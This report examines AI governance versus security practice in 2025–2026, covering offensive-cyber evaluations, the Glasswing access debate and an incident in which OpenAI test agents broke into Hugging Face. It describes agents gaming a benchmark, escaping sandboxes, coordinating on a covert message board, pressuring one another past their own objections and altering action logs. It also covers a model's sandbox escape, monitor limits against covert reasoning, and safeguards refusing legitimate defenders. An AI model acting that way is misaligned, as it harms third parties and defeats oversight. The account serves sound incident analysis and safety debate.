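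None of these surveys compared what governance staff and security staff think of each other, and most could not have, because they sampled mainly one side. The closest evidence is indirect. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 15% of respondents complained that the AI governance team was isolated from other teams, and 35% had trouble reporting on AI governance because it was poorly integrated with related subjects. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) covers more than 3,400 people from audit, governance, privacy and cybersecurity, so ISACA, a professional association, could have compared these groups. However, the first findings it announced were about oversight and accountability, and it reported them for all respondents combined.

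Who counts as an AI governance professional was still unsettled in September 2026, when Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* set out who belongs to the profession.

### Paper and protection

Security practitioners often complain that compliance produces documents instead of protection. For example, a hospital can forbid staff to paste patients' records into unapproved chatbots without blocking the chatbots or checking whether staff obey.

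The best-known recent figures come from EY (2026), which surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). EY concluded that companies were introducing AI faster than they were adapting their controls. Of the respondents, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said it could not detect unauthorised AI agents in its own systems. In addition, 47% knew that their company had bypassed governance to deploy AI faster, which *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) treats as a critical weakness. EY warned that "formal governance and operational effectiveness are not the same thing" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Companies’ AI strategies don’t account for their agentic tools*).

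Other surveys found the same pattern. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* describes a survey by the security vendor Check Point, in which 45% of organisations had documented AI security policies and 14% actively enforced and audited them. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of security chiefs had an AI policy and 71% had not tested their AI systems at all. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% had a policy but had done no testing.

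So practitioners are right that many companies have policies they don't enforce. The policies may still help, because the same companies might have been even less careful without them. When EY's respondents put AI projects through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. These reviews are a compliance procedure, and they apparently did some good. It is less clear how much, since a problem could be a misleading label or an exposed database.

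Zeltser's survey offers some support for writing down who is responsible, another practice that can look like paperwork. Respondents whose organisations hadn't decided who was responsible were about twice as likely as those whose CISO was accountable to have no dedicated control for any AI system or data. The group was small, and a careful company probably assigns responsibility and adopts dedicated controls anyway. A company without dedicated controls may still be protected, because respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had.

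These surveys don't show whether a rule reduces breaches. To find that out, researchers would need to compare similar companies before and after the rule applied to only some of them. Counting reported breaches would also be misleading, because many security rules require companies to look for breaches and report them. Suppose a company suffers ten breaches in a year, and notices and reports four. After a new rule, it suffers eight and reports seven. The official count nearly doubles even though the company suffers fewer breaches.

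The AI Act can't yet settle whether governance work is more than paperwork, because many of its rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Governance offices also often lack a good measure of their own results. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 61% of respondents named the absence of tangible metrics as an obstacle to reporting on their work. Without such metrics, a governance office has difficulty answering a security practitioner who dismisses its work as paperwork, even when that work has prevented a problem.

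### Whether compliance creates expertise

Defenders of compliance also argue that it builds expertise indirectly. Few companies will train their security staff in AI because of a persuasive argument about distant dangers, but they will do it to avoid a fine or keep a customer. Compliance therefore creates budgets for training, and the people trained can later work on problems that the rules never mentioned. In a small example of the first step, Harriet Farlow's security company earned money from governance work for the Australian Bureau of Statistics.

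The evidence for that first step is mixed. In the SANS survey, 43% of practitioners said internal risk management was the main driver of AI governance, 24% named regulation, and 24% named board concern. BCG and the research firm GLG surveyed 302 security chiefs in March 2026 and found they expected AI adoption to keep raising security spending for another one or two years. On these figures, companies would be spending more even without new rules. Regulation may matter more once that rise ends, because a company short of money can cut a voluntary programme more easily than one the law requires.

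Sentinella and colleagues found that 6% of organisations with less than $100,000 for AI governance were recruiting AI governance professionals, compared with 38% of those with more than $5 million. The difference may reflect company size, since big companies tend to have more money and more vacancies. Hiring experts also doesn't train existing staff. SANS found that 64% of organisations had a programme to prepare their staff for AI-driven security, up from 58%, but didn't trace the increase to compliance budgets.

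The claim that training builds expertise has the least evidence behind it. The SANS respondents listed university courses, online courses and mentoring, and Bromiley notes that the emphasis was on access to learning more than on what the work required. Nobody tested whether people who had taken the courses caught more mistakes. SANS could test this fairly easily by giving trained and untrained analysts the same AI-generated reports, some of them wrong, and counting the errors each group caught.

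### Tired of AI marketing

Security staff have another reason to be wary when a governance colleague brings them an AI problem. For more than a decade, vendors have sold them supposedly revolutionary AI products, many of which achieved little. Some of their doubts about AI's ability to hack also come from this experience.

Security practitioners have some grounds for caution from their experience with recent AI products. In the SANS survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year before. About two-thirds said that an AI tool had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than 20 times. One respondent treats AI as a "digital intern" and checks its work. Use of AI in cybersecurity still rose from 50% of organisations to 78% over the same year, which may explain part of the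 increase in reported shortcomings.

They seem less keen on products built specifically to protect AI. In Zeltser's survey these came last, after existing tools, features built into AI and cloud services, and controls that companies had made themselves. Zeltser was surprised, given how many such products are on sale. Waiting may be wise, because Jake Williams of the research firm IANS expects the right tool in 18 months to look nothing like those available now. But waiting is risky for companies that already use AI agents, because the credentials an agent uses, the data flowing through it and the software connecting it to other systems were the assets least likely to have dedicated protection.

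Governance offices also have reason to doubt vendors. When BCG looked for software to manage its AI risks, it compared the commercial products, found that none met its needs and built its own. There is little direct evidence of what governance staff think of security vendors in particular, but they might understandably be suspicious of a company like Check Point, which would benefit if readers of its survey decided that their AI needed more protection.

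The governance side has products to sell too. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises help with AI accountability, so EY gains if companies worry about the gaps it finds. The IAPP reported that 33% of respondents to its 2023 survey saw a lack of professional training and certification, both of which it sells. It wrote its 2025 report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and the report recommends the IAPP's own certificate. In *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (Muncaster, 2026), Bromiley says companies need people who "can catch what the tools miss", and SANS trains such people. All of these claims may be true. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a more positive sales argument, that the few companies with thorough controls over their AI agents also report savings. But companies that can afford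 thorough controls may simply be better run.

A company can test some vendors' claims by running a product on records of its own past attacks and counting how many it catches. If a product cuts an analyst's daily alerts from 200 to 20 but misses three of every ten real attacks, the analyst will notice the saved time at once but may not learn about the missed attacks for months. In the SANS survey, 45% of practitioners tracked the time and money AI saved, and only 25% tracked the share of real threats it caught.

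## Access to models that find software flaws, late 2025 to December 2026

In autumn 2025, two widely reported papers said that attackers were already relying heavily on AI. Security practitioners who were tired of AI marketing criticized both in detail. They were right about the first paper and partly right about the second. By spring 2026, AI models were finding serious software flaws faster than people could repair them, and the debate shifted to who should be allowed to use such models.

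### Doubts about AI-run attacks

The first paper came from researchers at MIT's business school and the security vendor Safe Security. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays. They cited advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, but none of those advisories mentioned AI, as Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that companies investigating real attacks still traced them to stolen passwords and equipment that nobody had updated (quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, said the paper's methods had made him laugh, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

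MIT took the paper offline by 31 October. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

The second paper, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), appeared about two weeks later. It described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

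Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. He also said that the methods were "off-the-shelf" and that existing products already detected them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had stepped in and which tasks ordinary tools could have done as well. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with firms and research labs.

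The complaint about missing evidence was fair. SC Media noted that practitioners normally look for indicators, third-party confirmation and statements from government agencies before they accept a claim this large, and most of them had only Anthropic's word. The complaint about off-the-shelf methods was also accurate. Anthropic itself had written that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them.

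The report's main claim was about how much human labour the operation needed. Klein thought the work would have taken about ten people without Claude. If people supplied only 10 to 20% of the effort, one or two could have done it, not counting the work of building the software that directed Claude, which he called the hardest part. Security practitioners pay attention to new techniques because they require new defences, but people who advise governments may care more about how many groups can now run an operation like this.

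Both concerns proved reasonable. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency also said that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

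### From Mythos to Zero Energy

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that AI could attack a network without skilled people beside it, which a sceptic could still doubt in November 2025. AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos finished the attack in three of its ten attempts, the first time any model had done so, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

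The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the simulation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI saw hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't easily prevent a model from gaining this ability by not training it to hack.

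AISI also measures the longest tasks, by human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, the length would grow about sixfold in a year instead of nearly tripling.

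The institute then built harder networks with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

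Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this network, because a model that could beat it only three times in four would manage twelve in a row about 3% of the time. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks. Again nobody was defending, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Defenders could make a large difference, because the NCSC has found that current automated attack tools are easy to detect, though it warns that later ones may be harder to spot.

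In other tests, some targets were still too hard for the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in a set on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. OpenAI had already said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

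The NCSC responded to the December result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Project Glasswing and the June executive order

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). One flaw Mythos found was 16 years old, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

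Some people outside the security profession thought the restriction was justified. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that it "sounds necessary to me" in the title of his post on the day of the announcement (Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare would join the project. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic now thought the main difficulty was checking, reporting and repairing flaws. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need access to the best tools. It wanted to release Mythos-level models generally but, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong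 enough to prevent misuse.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the same day. It set up a clearinghouse to coordinate searching for flaws, checking reports, and distributing repairs across government and critical infrastructure. It also created a voluntary arrangement for the government to see new frontier models before anyone else. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the National Security Agency defines which models count as national security matters, and that the government gets four weeks to consider them.

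Ten days later, at a Washington panel on the order, Ari Schwartz, who runs an industry group called the Cybersecurity Coalition, described what one Glasswing company had told him (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order*, 2026). Two years earlier, the company had faced about 50 flaws in a year that needed urgent repair. It now faced 40 a day, roughly 300 times as many, with fewer staff. The figures are second-hand and come from one unnamed company, though Schwartz said two others had described changes on a similar scale.

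The panel also suggested that reports could easily pile up at the clearinghouse. Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, said the clearinghouse had to coordinate repairs as well as share information, and that managing people and institutions might be harder than the technical work. Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast, a large internet provider, said engineers must test each repair in case it breaks something else. The moderator raised concerns about whether CISA had enough staff.

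By October, Anthropic had broadened and formalized its scheme. Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, all of which included Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks on security work.

### The case for a head start

Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to confirm the flaw, write and test a repair, and persuade everyone to install it. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a company's products, and its engineers can repair 20 a day. If everybody gets the model on the same day, attackers can use any of the 1,000 flaws at first, and each stays open for 25 days on average. If the company gets the model 50 days before attackers do, it can repair all the flaws before they start looking.

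Mythos makes the difference larger, because it often writes a working exploit for the flaw it finds. Schwartz said companies once had weeks or months after learning about a flaw before anyone exploited it. With a capable model, someone can exploit it the same day.

Defenders also have to use AI more carefully than attackers do. A hospital may have to cancel operations if its defensive AI agent shuts down the wrong server, while an attacker whose agent crashes somebody else's server can try another target. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that attacks would probably grow as automated defences struggled to keep up (Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

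The length of defenders' head start depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders.

### The case for wide, monitored access

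The security researcher Joshua Saxe draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that a determined attacker will soon have an open-weight model of similar ability and can retrain it to be more useful for attacks than a closed one. He also argues that restricting access keeps the best tools from most defenders. He wants AI companies to offer their strongest security models widely, monitor their use, and quickly cut off anyone who abuses them.

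He thinks defenders can win a race on these terms because they far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. AI also helps losing defenders more than it helps skilled, well-funded attackers, who can already get into almost any organisation. He notes that attackers have had AI that writes convincing scam messages for years, and it hasn't completely changed how they work.

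Much of this is plausible, but the advantage of having many defenders is easy to overstate. Each organisation has to protect its own systems, and an attacker can choose among them. If 10,000 companies use a flawed program and 95% install the fix within a week, 500 are still exposed. Having many defenders helps most when one of them can fix a flaw for all the others, as a software maker or cloud operator can. Glasswing let in those kinds of organisation first, which weakens Saxe's objection to it. But Glasswing doesn't help a small hospital that has no security staff and wasn't invited.

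Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models because specialist teams will spot them there. But the espionage group that Anthropic reported in 2025 used a closed model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice so odd that she wondered whether the hackers had wanted to be noticed. Monitoring let Anthropic ban the accounts and warn victims, but only after the group had broken into several organisations. In 2026 the NCSC said attackers were using both cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Resellers make monitoring harder because the AI company sees the reseller's account and may never learn who typed the request.

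Restricting access can also hurt defenders during an attack. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suffered a break-in that July, it used an open-weight model to defend itself.

Saxe wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models too. He fears that otherwise much of the democratic world will run Chinese models inside its most important systems. He accepts that releasing these models would give attackers more ability that nobody can monitor, but he considers dependence on China the greater danger. His position depends on a political judgment about China that experience in computer security can't settle.

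He would put most of the effort into what he calls "security tech debt", such as old software and accounts that have more permissions than they need. Kate Charlet, who leads security policy at Google, said on the June panel that defenders don't necessarily need the most advanced models to improve a lot. Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology blames the accumulated problems partly on a lack of incentives to build software securely from the start (Stifel, in *Securing the Frontier*). If she is right, giving every company a better model won't be enough, because many already know about old weaknesses and have chosen not to pay for repairs.

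### Agreement on the facts, disagreement on policy

People's professions don't reliably predict their views in this dispute. Rescorla, a security engineer, shares Saxe's doubt that companies can stop sophisticated misuse. But his July 2026 draft for policymakers says that attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time. He recommends concentrating on the harm that misuse causes, which for cyberattacks would presumably mean making systems harder to break into and quicker to recover. He also considers it critical that trusted developers offer both hosted and open-weight models.

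A reader could accept all of this and still support Glasswing. If attackers have the advantage for now, a few months of preparation are valuable, even if the restriction can't last. Another reader could argue that a few months are too short to justify leaving most defenders without the model.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries more about what happens to such restrictions afterwards. He says the US government tends to overreact to a danger, partly retreat after complaints, and keep some of the new control. By his account, officials at one point stopped Anthropic from widening Glasswing, told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models, and used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. The June order is voluntary, but Leicht expects that once the NSA sees every model first, it will be tempted to slow down the ones it dislikes. Classified information would then make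 its decisions hard for outsiders to challenge.

Leicht raises the same worry about securitisation, but he thinks the security risks are real and that governments will act on them whatever anyone says. He calls the case for open models a losing argument in Washington, because officials can reply that anyone who downloads a model can train out its safeguards. He therefore wants to spread power by keeping civilian agencies involved, having Congress pass a law soon, and giving independent evaluators a formal role.

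Leicht's account is partly a forecast, and the most worrying events in it hadn't happened when he wrote it. But it raises the question of who should choose which companies get access, which the argument between restriction and open access can leave out. In April, Anthropic decided which companies could use Mythos to protect themselves, and it left out some of their competitors. Chernow told the June panel that AI companies shouldn't make such choices alone, and proposed a public process involving the operators of critical infrastructure. She works for one of the largest of those operators, which might well get access earlier under that process. Moving the choice to the NSA would remove the AI company's commercial interest but would make the reasons for each decision harder to see.

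### What the 2026 numbers show

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert later reasoned that if Mythos was as dangerous as its developer, Anthropic, feared, similar open-weight models should have caused visible trouble once they appeared. In early autumn 2026 he wrote that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had reached the level of Mythos, and that little had changed in the month or so since GLM-5.3 was released. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos to everyone in April.

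A few weeks later, in what some people called "Black October", software makers disclosed a rush of critical flaws and incident responders struggled to keep up. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and said that he isn't a security expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the whole industry would have to change how it works with software. He also admitted that some people in the AI safety community had described the danger more reasonably than he had acknowledged.

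His test is weaker than it looks because GLM-5.3 came out roughly five months after Mythos, and Glasswing's partners had spent that time repairing flaws. A quiet September could mean that people had exaggerated the danger or that the repairs had worked.

The counts of flaws are just as hard to interpret. Lambert describes an exponential rise in recorded vulnerabilities and expects it to take a long time to level off. This may be good news, since somebody can repair a flaw once it is recorded. Most of these flaws probably existed in 2025 too, when fewer people knew about them. But once a flaw is published, attackers also know where to look on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the repair.

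The share of flaws that attackers exploit can also be misleading. If the number of recorded flaws doubled in a year from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers exploited 1% of them in both years, the number of exploited flaws would rise from 500 to 1,000. Saxe's supporters could still take the steady share as a sign that the additional discoveries hadn't helped attackers much. The true number of exploited flaws could be even higher, because attackers may start using some of the flaws a year later, and nobody can count exploitation that victims haven't noticed.

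The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure the number of attacks either. A flaw used once against one company counts the same as a flaw used against thousands. In early November the NCSC's experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries, although the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements could be true if attackers were mostly using AI to do what they had previously done by hand.

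Neither side's plan works unless people repair the flaws. In June, Anthropic announced that more than 10,000 serious flaws had been found, but did not say how many the partners had repaired.

A head start of a few months does little about the remaining flaws if only a small share has been repaired. Saxe's plan might not do better, because many maintainers of open-source software have little time or money for repairs, and giving the model to ten times as many defenders could just send those maintainers more reports. Anthropic said in June that it was discussing with other organisations how to expand this work, and some Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write the repairs.

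A count of repairs would also need careful reading. Suppose a public list shows 1,000 reported flaws, with only 50 marked as fixed. Maintainers may have repaired others without anyone updating the list, some reports may be only days old, and many of the remaining flaws may be minor or hard for an attacker to reach. Unrepaired flaws are most worrying if attackers can easily find them too, and the list doesn't show how likely that is or how many users installed the 50 repairs.

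Researchers could learn more from the dates when each flaw was found, reported and repaired, and from whether attackers later used it. They could then compare the software of Glasswing's first partners with similar software whose makers got access later. This comparison would probably still overstate the scheme's benefit, because Anthropic started with companies like Microsoft and Google, which have large security teams and would have repaired their flaws faster than most companies anyway.

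## The Hugging Face break-in and the dispute over its cause, July to October 2026

The dispute over restricted access was mainly about people who might use AI models to attack others. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and about 700 of the agents under test took part. Many security practitioners blamed a badly built sandbox and poor monitoring. Many AI safety researchers called the break-in a loss of control, because the agents had acted against what their operators clearly wanted.

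### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a known vulnerability in real software and has to turn it into a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. It ran the agents in sandboxes whose only intended outside connection was to an internal service for installing software.

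Agents had been misusing that service for weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in training left a note there on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. By the end of the month agents had exchanged messages and reached the internet, and an internal OpenAI team had noticed examples of both. On 4 July heavy use by the agents knocked the service offline. The security team rebuilt it, which incidentally deleted the messages. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered, and testing soon resumed.

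By 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access again. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online. The next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they then reached several internal systems and copied a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security team got its own alert only on 19 July, after agents had spent several days attacking OpenAI's research computers. The team linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on 21 July.

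Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused to help. The work required submitting real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was harming defenders. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that AI safety advocates worried instead about what would happen when open-weight models caught up with the ones that had carried out the attack.

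### What the agents wanted

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

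OpenAI initially said the agents broke in to steal answers, but METR found that they did so mainly to learn how the test was graded. Some ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right flag without attacking the target. But they had read the published paper about the test and expected a grader to check how they had obtained the flag, so they went looking for clues about that grader on Hugging Face.

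OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have submitted the flag days earlier and passed, so the break-in did not raise the agents' scores.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the agreed questions left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Redwood Research and METR wrote that they had not caught the model lying but could not rule out that it had. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026), two journalists at the AI policy newsletter Transformer, found the investigation's limits more alarming than the attack.

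### The case that this was an ordinary security failure

The security engineer Marius Horatau argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that the sandboxes were not really separate, because they all shared one service that had internet access. Sandboxes have been failing for more than 30 years, he says, so browser makers add further barriers and alarms on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get out. In his account, OpenAI took a model trained to exploit weaknesses, told it to be persistent and put it in an environment full of them.

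His best evidence concerns what people did. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced it to agents using the service as a message board and a route onto the network, but the on-call adviser said there was no need to stop the test. In July, agents used material left over from an earlier attack on the service to take control of it again. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

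Heidy Khlaaf, who in 2023 had criticised AI developers for borrowing safety terms without adopting the procedures behind them, was also unimpressed. "Sandboxes are actually notoriously insecure," she told Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems, including some in nuclear power plants, where operators often physically isolate systems from the internet, a standard that a sandbox able to download software doesn't meet.

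OpenAI has conceded much of this. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate how well they would have worked, because OpenAI tuned them on this incident while investigating it. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

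### The case that this was loss of control

Horatau's account leaves out that the agents were told to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope or wrong, but did it anyway. Of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in.

One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Others refused and left. Some agents stopped their own tasks to do jobs for the group, including experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing.

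Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the AI safety community, accepted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI might have botched its test environment, but thought that anyone who described the event as something other than "a misaligned AI going rogue" was missing the point. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that in her personal view the incident was a major warning shot that might be the last.

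It is less clear that the agents had a goal of their own. OpenAI had told them to pass a test, and nearly everything they did began as an attempt to pass it. OpenAI hadn't asked for the methods they used or for their later loyalty to a group of other agents. A practitioner can call this a program exploiting a badly designed test. A safety researcher would answer that people have always feared this kind of failure, a system pursuing its given goal by means nobody would have approved.

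### Disagreements about the facts

The two readings share most of their facts. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger close to the AI safety community, complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI thought its problem was "mostly prosaic". But he had also called the incident "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure, on top of the misalignment" in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*. Hobbhahn said the incident should make AI companies improve their own security as well as worry about loss of control. Horatau accepts that what happened depended on the model as well as on its environment.

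OpenAI's later experiments partly supported both sides. When the company repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. That suggests the set-up mattered a great deal, as practitioners had said. But OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had helped to produce the model. As the run went on, agents cheated in more elaborate ways and sent one another more unauthorised messages, and training rewarded some of the cheating. The model had therefore probably acquired these habits before anyone put it in the badly built sandbox.

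One factual disagreement is whether such behaviour will become harder to detect. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering records of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. They also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which helps explain why monitors that read it work so well after the fact. Safety researchers expect later models to reason more covertly. If they are right, these monitors, the best means of detection available in July 2026, will become less effective as models improve, and companies will depend more on barriers that work regardless of a model's reasoning.

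The two sides also disagree about how much skill the attack showed. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Many practitioners didn't consider it a milestone in hacking, because leaked credentials and a poorly protected environment had helped the agents. But the agents also found and used previously unknown flaws at both companies. METR thought the agents had achieved things by pooling their work that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

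A fuller investigation could settle some of this. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators could also train a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, people who put alignment first would have a specific thing to fix. If the behaviour appears however the model is trained, the case for stronger containment would be better.

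### Which remedy comes first

People who agree about what happened in July can still disagree about what to do next. Horatau and Khlaaf would start with containment. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that the company always tried to fix the holes, but that it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Anthropic had also revealed in April that its Mythos model had made an unauthorised escape, which one of its researchers learned about when the model emailed him during lunch in a park. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, also wanted stronger containment, but thought people should prepare for a world in which even best practice isn't good enough.

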